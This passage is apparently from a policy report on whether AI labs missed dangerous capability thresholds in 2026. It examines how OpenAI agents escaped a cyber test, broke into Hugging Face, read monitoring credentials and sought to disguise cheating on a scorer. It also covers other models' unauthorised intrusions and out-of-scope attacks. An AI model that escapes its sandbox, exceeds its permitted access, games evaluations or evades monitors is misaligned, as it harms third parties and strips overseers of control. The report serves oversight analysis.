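Press accounts differ on what led to OpenAI's September training pause. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes it to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its own models' behaviour.

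OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting on its own judgement. Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", because OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The company confirmed the delay the day before its annual developer conference, which was bad timing commercially. But the Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, so we can't tell when OpenAI would otherwise have announced it. OpenAI also based the decision on the model's behaviour rather than on whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

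The timing suggests that the attack on Hugging Face changed how OpenAI responded to its own evidence. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the incident had started a broader shift in how labs think about scaling safely. Before the attack, companies had given Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex precautionary designations and extra safeguards, but still released all three. Astra's results were far more alarming than those models' results, so OpenAI might have slowed down even without the attack. Because the attack and Astra's results came within weeks of each other, the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

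It is harder to tell what prompted Anthropic's decisions. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face revealed the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. At the end of August it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The intrusions dated back to April, so the news about Hugging Face very likely had some influence on when Anthropic found them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, but does not say what prompted the delay.

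Both companies published information that embarrassed them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and its report on the attack included the missed alerts. But this openness took time and some pressure. When Fortune published *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) on 24 July, experts were still asking which models had been involved and how they had escaped. By the time the technical report appeared in late August, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Preserving documents makes it harder to conceal warnings, but it could also make staff more reluctant to put them in writing.

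### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of the voluntary system legally binding. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

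SB 53 also covers models that a company never releases. The framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, every three months by default. The public does not see these summaries.

SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is about 13 minutes of revenue for OpenAI at its August rate. The regulator would first have to show that its reading of the framework is correct, so a dispute like the one over "in conjunction with" could end up in court. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

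Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks are protected from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act on it. The law does not cover reports to outside researchers, so it gives little help to an employee who takes a concern to an evaluator instead.

The European Union's AI Act imposes heavier penalties than California's law but covers fewer internal models. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.2 billion for a company with revenue of $40 billion. OpenAI appears to have written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with both laws in mind. Its headings include the European term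 "systemic risk" and the Californian term "critical safety incident".

The European duties apply once a model is on the market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before then. The Next Web notes that this may exempt the internal research model that OpenAI described as the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never put it on sale. Anthropic's Model 2 would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason, although Anthropic's summaries for California would have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, so a lab does not have to report an incident it has not recognised.

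## Has a lab already crossed a threshold without recognising it?

The strongest candidate for an unrecognised crossing is a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it Internal Model 1. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a small number of staff used it. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents.

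In July 2026, agents running on this model, with some help from Sol, escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents could already produce the test's answers by cheating, and wanted to find out how the scoring worked so that they could disguise the cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

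### How long OpenAI took to notice

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known reaction |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet although their task did not allow it | Around this time an internal team saw this, and some of the messages |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator rights over a shared software service | An alert led responders to the message board; on-call staff let the test continue |
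| 4–7 July | Their activity brought the service down | Responders found the takeover, closed the routes they knew of and let cyber tests resume |
| 8–13 July | They found new ways out, and broke into Hugging Face between the 11th and the 13th | Unaware of the attack |
| 16–17 July | They kept working against OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced an intrusion; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
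| 19 July | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual activity started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and went public |

OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack ended and about eight weeks after agents first got round their internet restrictions. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the FBI knew of the attack by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

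The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI's network, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not been active there, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face. Axios reported that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A further delay could therefore have made the agents harder to detect.

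Some of the behaviour that OpenAI was slow to notice was also evidence of capability. On 6 July the company told the maker of the shared software service about a flaw that its agents had found and used. Some of its staff therefore knew, five days before the break-in, that the agents could exploit a previously unknown flaw in real software. That alone did not point to the Critical level, because Sol had already found such flaws in June while remaining at High. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July with the known routes closed, and agents were back on the internet the next day. This was stronger evidence, because a second escape so soon after the repairs is much less likely to be luck than a single escape.

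The test, ExploitGym, could not have shown any of this, so OpenAI needed to read what the agents were doing to learn what they were capable of. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent stuck on one of them was scored as failing, even while it was helping to break into a company's servers. The score could also have been too high, because the scorer would accept an answer obtained by cheating.

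### Did the research model reach the Critical level?

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan reported that several AI safety experts thought the model had probably reached Critical. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the model met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion, since the model had worked alone over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained several unknown flaws together. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said OpenAI should explain how the threshold works if the model did not cross it.

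Johnston also raised the main doubt. The first of the two Critical conditions requires exploits "of all severity levels", and he thought this might mean more serious flaws than those used against Hugging Face, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. On 19 July agents took over a machine in OpenAI's network by exploiting its operating system, but the flaw they used was already public. Astra's operating-system exploits later supplied the missing evidence.

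Comparing the evidence for the two models part by part gives a less expected result.

| What the definition asks for | Research model, July | Astra, by 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits of unknown flaws | Yes, in software used by OpenAI and at Hugging Face | Yes, in a browser and an operating system |
| All severity levels | Doubtful | Plausible |
| Many hardened, critical systems | Hugging Face's servers and a service in OpenAI's research network | A browser, a browser component and an operating system |
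| No human intervention | None for days | Experts led some of the tests; OpenAI does not detail their part |
| A whole new attack from a general goal | Yes, on a real company that nobody had told the agents to attack | No direct test described |

The evidence for Astra is stronger than the evidence for the research model on the first condition, which covers every row of the table except the last. The second condition is enough by itself, and there the research model had gone further in July than anything OpenAI reported about Astra in September. The research model's agents started with a puzzle to solve and devised the rest of the campaign themselves, including the choice of victim.

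There are three reasons to hesitate before calling this a crossing. The first is that Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target. The attack relied partly on 14 users' credentials that had been left exposed in public, which is a common weakness but not a sign of a well-defended system. OpenAI's High level already covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so the company could classify the attack as High. But its own technical report makes that harder to argue. In the section on security lessons, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", without the qualifier "reasonably". OpenAI may not have had the framework's definitions in mind when it wrote that, but it had investigated the attack in detail.

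It is also unclear whether a threshold for a model covers what hundreds of copies of it do together. According to OpenAI, the message board amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". If each agent had a 0.5% chance of finding a way in, 700 agents working independently would have a 97% chance that at least one succeeded, and these agents also shared what they found. Some of them used far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow. But this is a weak defence of the lower rating, because OpenAI's rules call for testing inside the best available harness, and agents that share notes are a kind of harness, even if these ones built it themselves. A well-funded attacker with the model's weights could also run 700 copies.

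The third reason is that one attack shows that success is possible, but not how often attacks would succeed. This matters less for Critical than for most thresholds, because the definition doesn't specify a success rate.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) raises a different objection, that the attack should not have surprised anyone. Based on expert assessments and cyber benchmarks, Epoch already expected that frontier models without safeguards could do this. AISI had found that Claude Mythos 5 and Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. Epoch's index of hacking ability put both models far above the earlier trend. AISI had also described a model that was accidentally given an impossible challenge and tried to get into the infrastructure running the test.

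Epoch's account is good evidence that OpenAI had enough information about what its models could do, but it raises a question about OpenAI's ratings. If the attack needed only the abilities that tests had revealed by June, then either High includes the ability to break into a real company unaided, or some models were already at Critical and OpenAI had the test results.

The research model probably met the second condition on a plain reading, but OpenAI can still defend a narrower reading of "hardened". A case counts as an undrawn conclusion only if the evidence meets the threshold on every reasonable reading, so this remains a borderline case of a missed crossing, though a much stronger one than any other so far.

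Sol's rating is easier to defend. One of its agents repeated a research agent's exploit on a different Hugging Face server, but its attempts to go further failed. Other Sol agents copied or read small amounts of private data. This fits the June finding that Sol could carry out parts of an attack but not a complete one.

### What OpenAI has said about the rating

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the Critical definition. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after the company's review. The report came out on 26 August. As of December 2026, there is no known public classification of the research model.

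OpenAI's other statements bear on the question but don't settle it. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed "previous models", including Sol, at High, but that phrase may or may not include a prototype that it never planned to release. On 1 September it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", which would be true even if the research model had the same ability but was never designated. Two days later it described Astra as its "first model to reach the Critical level", which, taken literally, means that the research model had not reached it. OpenAI has not explained the change of wording, and the later phrase appears in a summary for general readers, so it is weak evidence of a considered finding.

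OpenAI has kept rating the models it releases. On 5 November it gave a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Compared with these results, the July evidence on severity looks weak. The results add less evidence on "many systems", because the flaws are all in Firefox and Linux.

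The silence about the research model may be innocent, because a rating would not have changed how OpenAI handled it. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the research model (OpenAI, 2026), although staff found and shut down one more model from the same family a day later. Taking a model out of use is stricter than any safeguard that a Critical rating requires.

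The rating would still have mattered, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Rating the research model Critical would have meant admitting that OpenAI had trained and tested it without the protections it had promised. Astra's designation involved no such admission, since OpenAI announced at the same time that safeguards were ready. The company therefore had more to lose from rating the research model than from rating Astra, though nothing public shows that this is why it stayed silent.

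Johnston's second complaint does not depend on the Critical level. In February, OpenAI had defended leaving out some of the safeguards for High by arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for long periods. The models in the July attack worked alone for days, so he asked where the safeguards were this time. OpenAI could no longer use its February argument, but it might argue that the safeguards were not yet due. At High, they are required before large-scale internal deployment, and only a few staff used the research model. Under the framework, OpenAI decides whether 1,200 agents in a test count as "large-scale".

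### Was Astra's designation in time?

OpenAI handled Astra very differently. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and tests over "the past few days". It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Over the next 25 days it used ExploitBench, the newer set of browser flaws and the experts' assessments to gather the evidence for a firm finding.

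OpenAI responded quickly to the first alarming test results. It reached a precautionary judgement within a few days and acted on it without waiting for certainty. However, the delay between Astra gaining the ability and that judgement is unknown. Astra was already in training in July, when some of that training stopped during the two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack. Nobody outside the company can say which version of the model first met the definition, or how staff were using it at the time. Scores for earlier versions on the same tests would largely settle this, if OpenAI has them.

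The delay matters because OpenAI tightened its controls when it made the finding. After the July attack, it required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. It did not extend that requirement to every use of Astra with tools until after 7 August. OpenAI had monitored some internal use before then, so Astra may have been monitored, but the stricter rule did not cover ordinary work with it.

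The one earlier warning came on 19 July, when agents running on another unreleased model from the same family as Astra gave themselves administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI stresses that this was a distinct model, trained differently from Astra after pretraining. The agents also relied on keys and code left by earlier agents, so the incident is much weaker evidence of skill than it first appears. Still, it was a reason to test Astra's hacking ability as soon as possible, and the important results came about two and a half weeks later.

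OpenAI had shown it could act sooner. In December 2025 it said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Scores on a hacking exercise had just risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The first model it treated as High arrived two months after that statement. If OpenAI had assumed the same about Critical in June, when Sol was finding unknown flaws in widely used software, both Astra and the research model would have had stronger safeguards before anyone knew whether they needed them.

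OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the July attack. The agents were working without them because safeguards would have made the capability test understate what the models could do. A lab therefore takes its greatest risk with an unclassified model when it tests the model's full capabilities to classify it.

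OpenAI may therefore have reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber ability late, but this is unproven. The precautionary designation covered that ability from 7 August, and the finding on 1 September came before release. OpenAI's restrictions also went further than those under most of the precautionary designations in 2025, because they covered the model's development as well as its use by customers.

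### Intrusions that surfaced months later

After the Hugging Face attack, developers searched their records and found other incidents. In July Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, the first time about three months earlier. In August OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had in June accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Axios notes that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

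These delays show that nobody had been looking at those runs closely enough to see a model enter somebody else's systems, which is far more visible than a model getting better at a task. Such events are also rare enough for spot checks to miss. If each of Anthropic's three cases involved a single run, a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 10,000 about a 20% chance. A company that wants to find such cases has to check all its runs, at least with an automated monitor.

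The same incidents are poor evidence of a missed capability threshold. Anthropic attributed its intrusions to misconfigured evaluations, in which a model may have been able to reach real systems without breaking out of the test environment. The skill it then needed depends on how well the organisations had protected their systems. Access to a government portal can likewise require a sophisticated attack or only an exposed password. An agent that entered a system it shouldn't have may have shown poor judgement but only ordinary ability.

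Anthropic also has no capability threshold specifically for cyber attack, so even a highly skilled intrusion by one of its models could not count as an unrecognised crossing. This is a limit of the definition, because a developer that sets no threshold in an area cannot miss one there. The intrusion would be no less serious for the organisations affected.

The search could still have been useful for judging capability. Each intrusion comes with a record of what the model attempted and how far it got, on a target that no tester had simplified. A developer could compare those records with its thresholds, as it would the results of a planned test. OpenAI published enough about the Hugging Face attack for outsiders to attempt the comparison, but there is probably too little public information to do this for the Medicare case.

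### Dangers that would leave no victim

The best-documented candidates all involve hacking, partly because hacking can leave evidence. If a model breaks out of a test, there are logs, and there may be a victim who reports it. The ability to help an expert design a new biological weapon would leave no such trace unless somebody asked the model for that help, so the absence of incidents in biology is very weak evidence that no lab has missed a crossing there.

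The only evidence that Astra is below OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology comes from tests. OpenAI treats the model as High, and concluded that it was below Critical because it fell short on four tests of biological design. On the closest, Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as Sol, against an indicative threshold of 0.600. The other three tests are new, and Astra missed their thresholds by wider margins. OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts to choose those thresholds, which it calls preliminary and difficult to set. The results suggest that Astra is probably below Critical, but the four tests cover only part of the work that the Critical threshold describes.

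A fifth test, which OpenAI is retiring, shows that a low score can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and exactly one did in every task. Astra scored 0.0%, compared with 7.6% for Sol. A version of Astra trained to comply with requests also scored 0.0%, so refusal is an unlikely explanation. Picking one candidate at random would be right about a fifth of the time. Unless the scoring required much more than picking the right protein, Astra's score has more to do with how it approached the task than with its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI also found that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test's software that only one answer was correct, which could have raised their scores.

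None of this suggests that Astra has reached Critical in biology, but if it had, outsiders would see little difference. The research model's possible crossing, by contrast, became public within days of the attack.

### The cases side by side

The table sorts the main cases by four ways a developer can miss a threshold: it runs no test, gets a misleading score, never concludes that the threshold was crossed, or concludes it late. The evidence column rates how strong the evidence is that a developer missed a crossing, not how serious the incident was.

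| Case | Way it could be a miss | Evidence of a missed crossing | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model, cyber, July 2026 | Undrawn conclusion | Moderate to strong; depends on "hardened" and on counting many agents as one model | No known public rating; calls Astra its first Critical model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber, June–July 2026 | Misleading score | Weak; it mostly repeated what other agents had found | High |
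| Astra, cyber, before 7 August 2026 | Late conclusion | Weak to moderate; nobody outside knows when it gained the ability | Could not rule out Critical on 7 August; Critical on 1 September |
| Astra, biology, September 2026 | Misleading score | Weak; below all four thresholds, but the tests are narrow | High as a precaution, not Critical |
| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research, February 2026 | Undrawn conclusion | Weak; benchmarks no longer ruled it out, but METR also judged the risk very low | Ruled out, mainly on staff judgement |
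| Anthropic's models, weapons, energy and robotics research | No test | None either way | Tests AI research first |
| Anthropic's intrusions, from April 2026 | None shown; missed behaviour | Very weak, and no cyber threshold to cross | Disclosed them after its July review |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal, June 2026 | None shown; missed behaviour | Very weak; the skill involved is unclear | Discovered the access in August |
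| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, biology, 2025; GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber, February 2026 | None; precautionary designations | None at the levels designated | Treated each as past the threshold without proof |

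## Can staged release and outside testing catch what a lab misses?

A lab's tests can miss a dangerous ability without lasting harm if somebody notices it before many people can exploit it, and there is a good case that somebody usually will. A lab can first give a new model to a few outsiders, who try it on real work and notice things the tests missed. The lab widens access only if nothing alarming turns up, and if something does, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Government testers, research groups and security firms also examine the model with different methods, and they are unlikely to all overlook the same ability. Even if they do, harm still requires a person or agent to use the ability against a target with weak enough defences.

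### Widening access in steps

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. In February it withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a version about a twelfth of that size, then two larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. In November it released the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had published their own replica.

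Holding a model back helps only until someone else offers an equally capable one. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model will match the hacking ability of September's Astra between January and April 2027.

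In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to a group of critical industry partners, to give defenders a head start in preparing for a model with unusual hacking skill. AISI published its own evaluation about a week later.

OpenAI restricted what Astra could be used for as well as who could use it. In August it said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model, and that it would recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier work. In September it released the model but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Its Daybreak Blue programme for defenders was to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company admitted the limits would also block some legitimate security work.

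Ordinary customers therefore use the same model behind refusals and filters, and the restriction works only as well as those safeguards do. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the refusals. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI also runs separate classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

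More fundamentally, OpenAI could restrict Astra's cyber functions only because it had recognised how dangerous they were. A lab that has missed an ability doesn't know which function to restrict, so its first general release may give that ability to everyone.

### What early users can find

How much a lab learns from an early stage depends on who takes part. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in one session in 10,000 because few people try anything that would reveal it. Fifty testers with 20 sessions each would have a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. If 100,000 customers had 20 sessions each, someone would almost certainly see it, but it would appear about 200 times over those sessions.

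Specialists attempt harder tasks. If they encountered the ability in one session in 100, a group of fifty would almost certainly find it. A small first stage therefore works well when the lab already suspects a danger and can choose suitable testers, but poorly when the lab hasn't thought of the danger.

Outsiders have found abilities that, as far as the public record shows, the developer had not noticed. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues, who did not work for OpenAI, tested an OpenAI model that anyone could pay to use. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the problems raised its accuracy on one arithmetic test from 17.7% to 78.7%.

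That ability was harmless. No equally clear public case is known of early users finding a dangerous ability that led to a model being judged past a threshold. This may mean that labs have missed little, but a customer who discovers how to use a model to break into a company has no reason to tell the lab.

### What outside testers receive

Professional testers deliberately look for such abilities, but they depend on the developer for access to the model, time to test it and often permission to publish. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. It reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that testers of o3 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The testers included the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, a security laboratory since renamed Irregular.

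METR had relatively little time to test o3 compared with the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more elicitation would raise o3's scores, and warned that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk. Apollo had three days with Astra a year later, which suggests that short testing periods were still a problem.

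*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes. Readers of a reassuring report may not be able to tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues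 also warn that a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because the systems keep changing.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* avoided some of these problems. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than when a model is released. The companies still approved which private information METR could disclose.

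### Two findings from outside OpenAI

AISI's tests of Astra show that outside testing can catch behaviour a lab's own tests miss. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had appeared much better behaved than Sol. AISI found the opposite in simulations before release. Astra completed unrequested attacks on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

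Both sets of results may be right, because they come from different situations. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and it cautions that signs of a simulation may have changed Astra's behaviour. But anyone who saw only OpenAI's tests would have concluded that the new model was safer in this respect in every situation. The security company Socket notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI described outside findings of this kind in Astra's system card but left them out of its launch announcement. So the outside test produced the information before customers got the model, and OpenAI decided what to do with it.

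AISI's other finding bears directly on a capability threshold. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models received one goal, to gain control of the research systems, and had to work out the rest. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while Sol had never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, at 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under those conditions is at least 78%.

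When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, it described no direct test of the second condition in its definition of Critical, a whole new attack from a general goal. AISI's result helps fill that gap and supports the rating. Sol's failures also support the June decision to keep it at High.

This support is incomplete. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows defences. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra improved at most difficulty levels but solved none of the hardest challenges.

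The timing is less encouraging, because AISI published about three months after GPT-6 Astra's release and two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI may have told OpenAI earlier, but if OpenAI had wrongly rated Astra below Critical, this public correction would have come long after release. AISI had also underestimated the pace of progress. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

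### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September 2026 that labs let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators this access. This addresses the weakness of testing a finished model, because embedded evaluators can follow the model's training, read records of its internal use and ask staff what worries them.

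The two companies have carried it out differently.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
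| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what staff say | No special rule reported | OpenAI must confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently |

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and only METR is in the top tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

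*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report from inside Anthropic, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which determines whether Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been met. It states that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

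That reason is plausible, and it points to a lasting problem. The best evidence that a lab has sped up its research is likely to include the methods it used, which it especially wants to keep from competitors. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions but check little of its reasoning. METR's right to say what is missing helps readers know how much they are taking on trust.

OpenAI's first four assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research group, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.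 None of the assessments is mainly meant to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, although an evaluator who reads training records might notice signs that it has.

Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement because nobody forced OpenAI into it, but he argues it falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

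The lack of Slack access matters especially for catching thresholds that a lab has crossed without recognising it. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet in May, weeks before the company understood what was happening. Evaluators are more likely to find an early observation like that in staff conversations than in test results.

Evaluators may also have reasons not to find fault. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with the lab. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against giving the job to firms that do other significant business with the lab. METR and the other nonprofits have less at stake commercially, but they still depend on the lab for access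 to the models they test.

### What was in force in December 2026

Most of these arrangements depend on the companies' consent.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | What it requires by law |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Running | Nothing; labs take part voluntarily |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Working since October | Nothing; Anthropic agreed to it |
| OpenAI's four assessments | Pilots announced in November | Nothing; OpenAI agreed to them |
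| White House accord | Signed on 29 September by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Nothing enforceable; signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published framework and reports on internal risks, but no outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nearly identical wording on internal use |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits start in January 2028 | Outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan |

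The Illinois law will be the first of the three state laws to require an outside audit. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that the auditor will check whether a company followed its plan, not whether the plan is any good. A company with a vague threshold could pass the audit and still fail to notice when a model crosses it. But the audit could catch a lab that skipped a promised test, and it would give an outsider a legal reason to look.

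California's reports on internal risk get little scrutiny by comparison. According to Transformer, a single science adviser reviews them, and the state cannot compel a company to change anything in response. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in the article, believes that even the Hugging Face attack would not have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three state laws.

Governments can also act after the event. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. The threat of a lawsuit may make labs check more carefully, but a lawsuit cannot reveal a crossed threshold in time to prevent the harm.

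### Observers with the same blind spot

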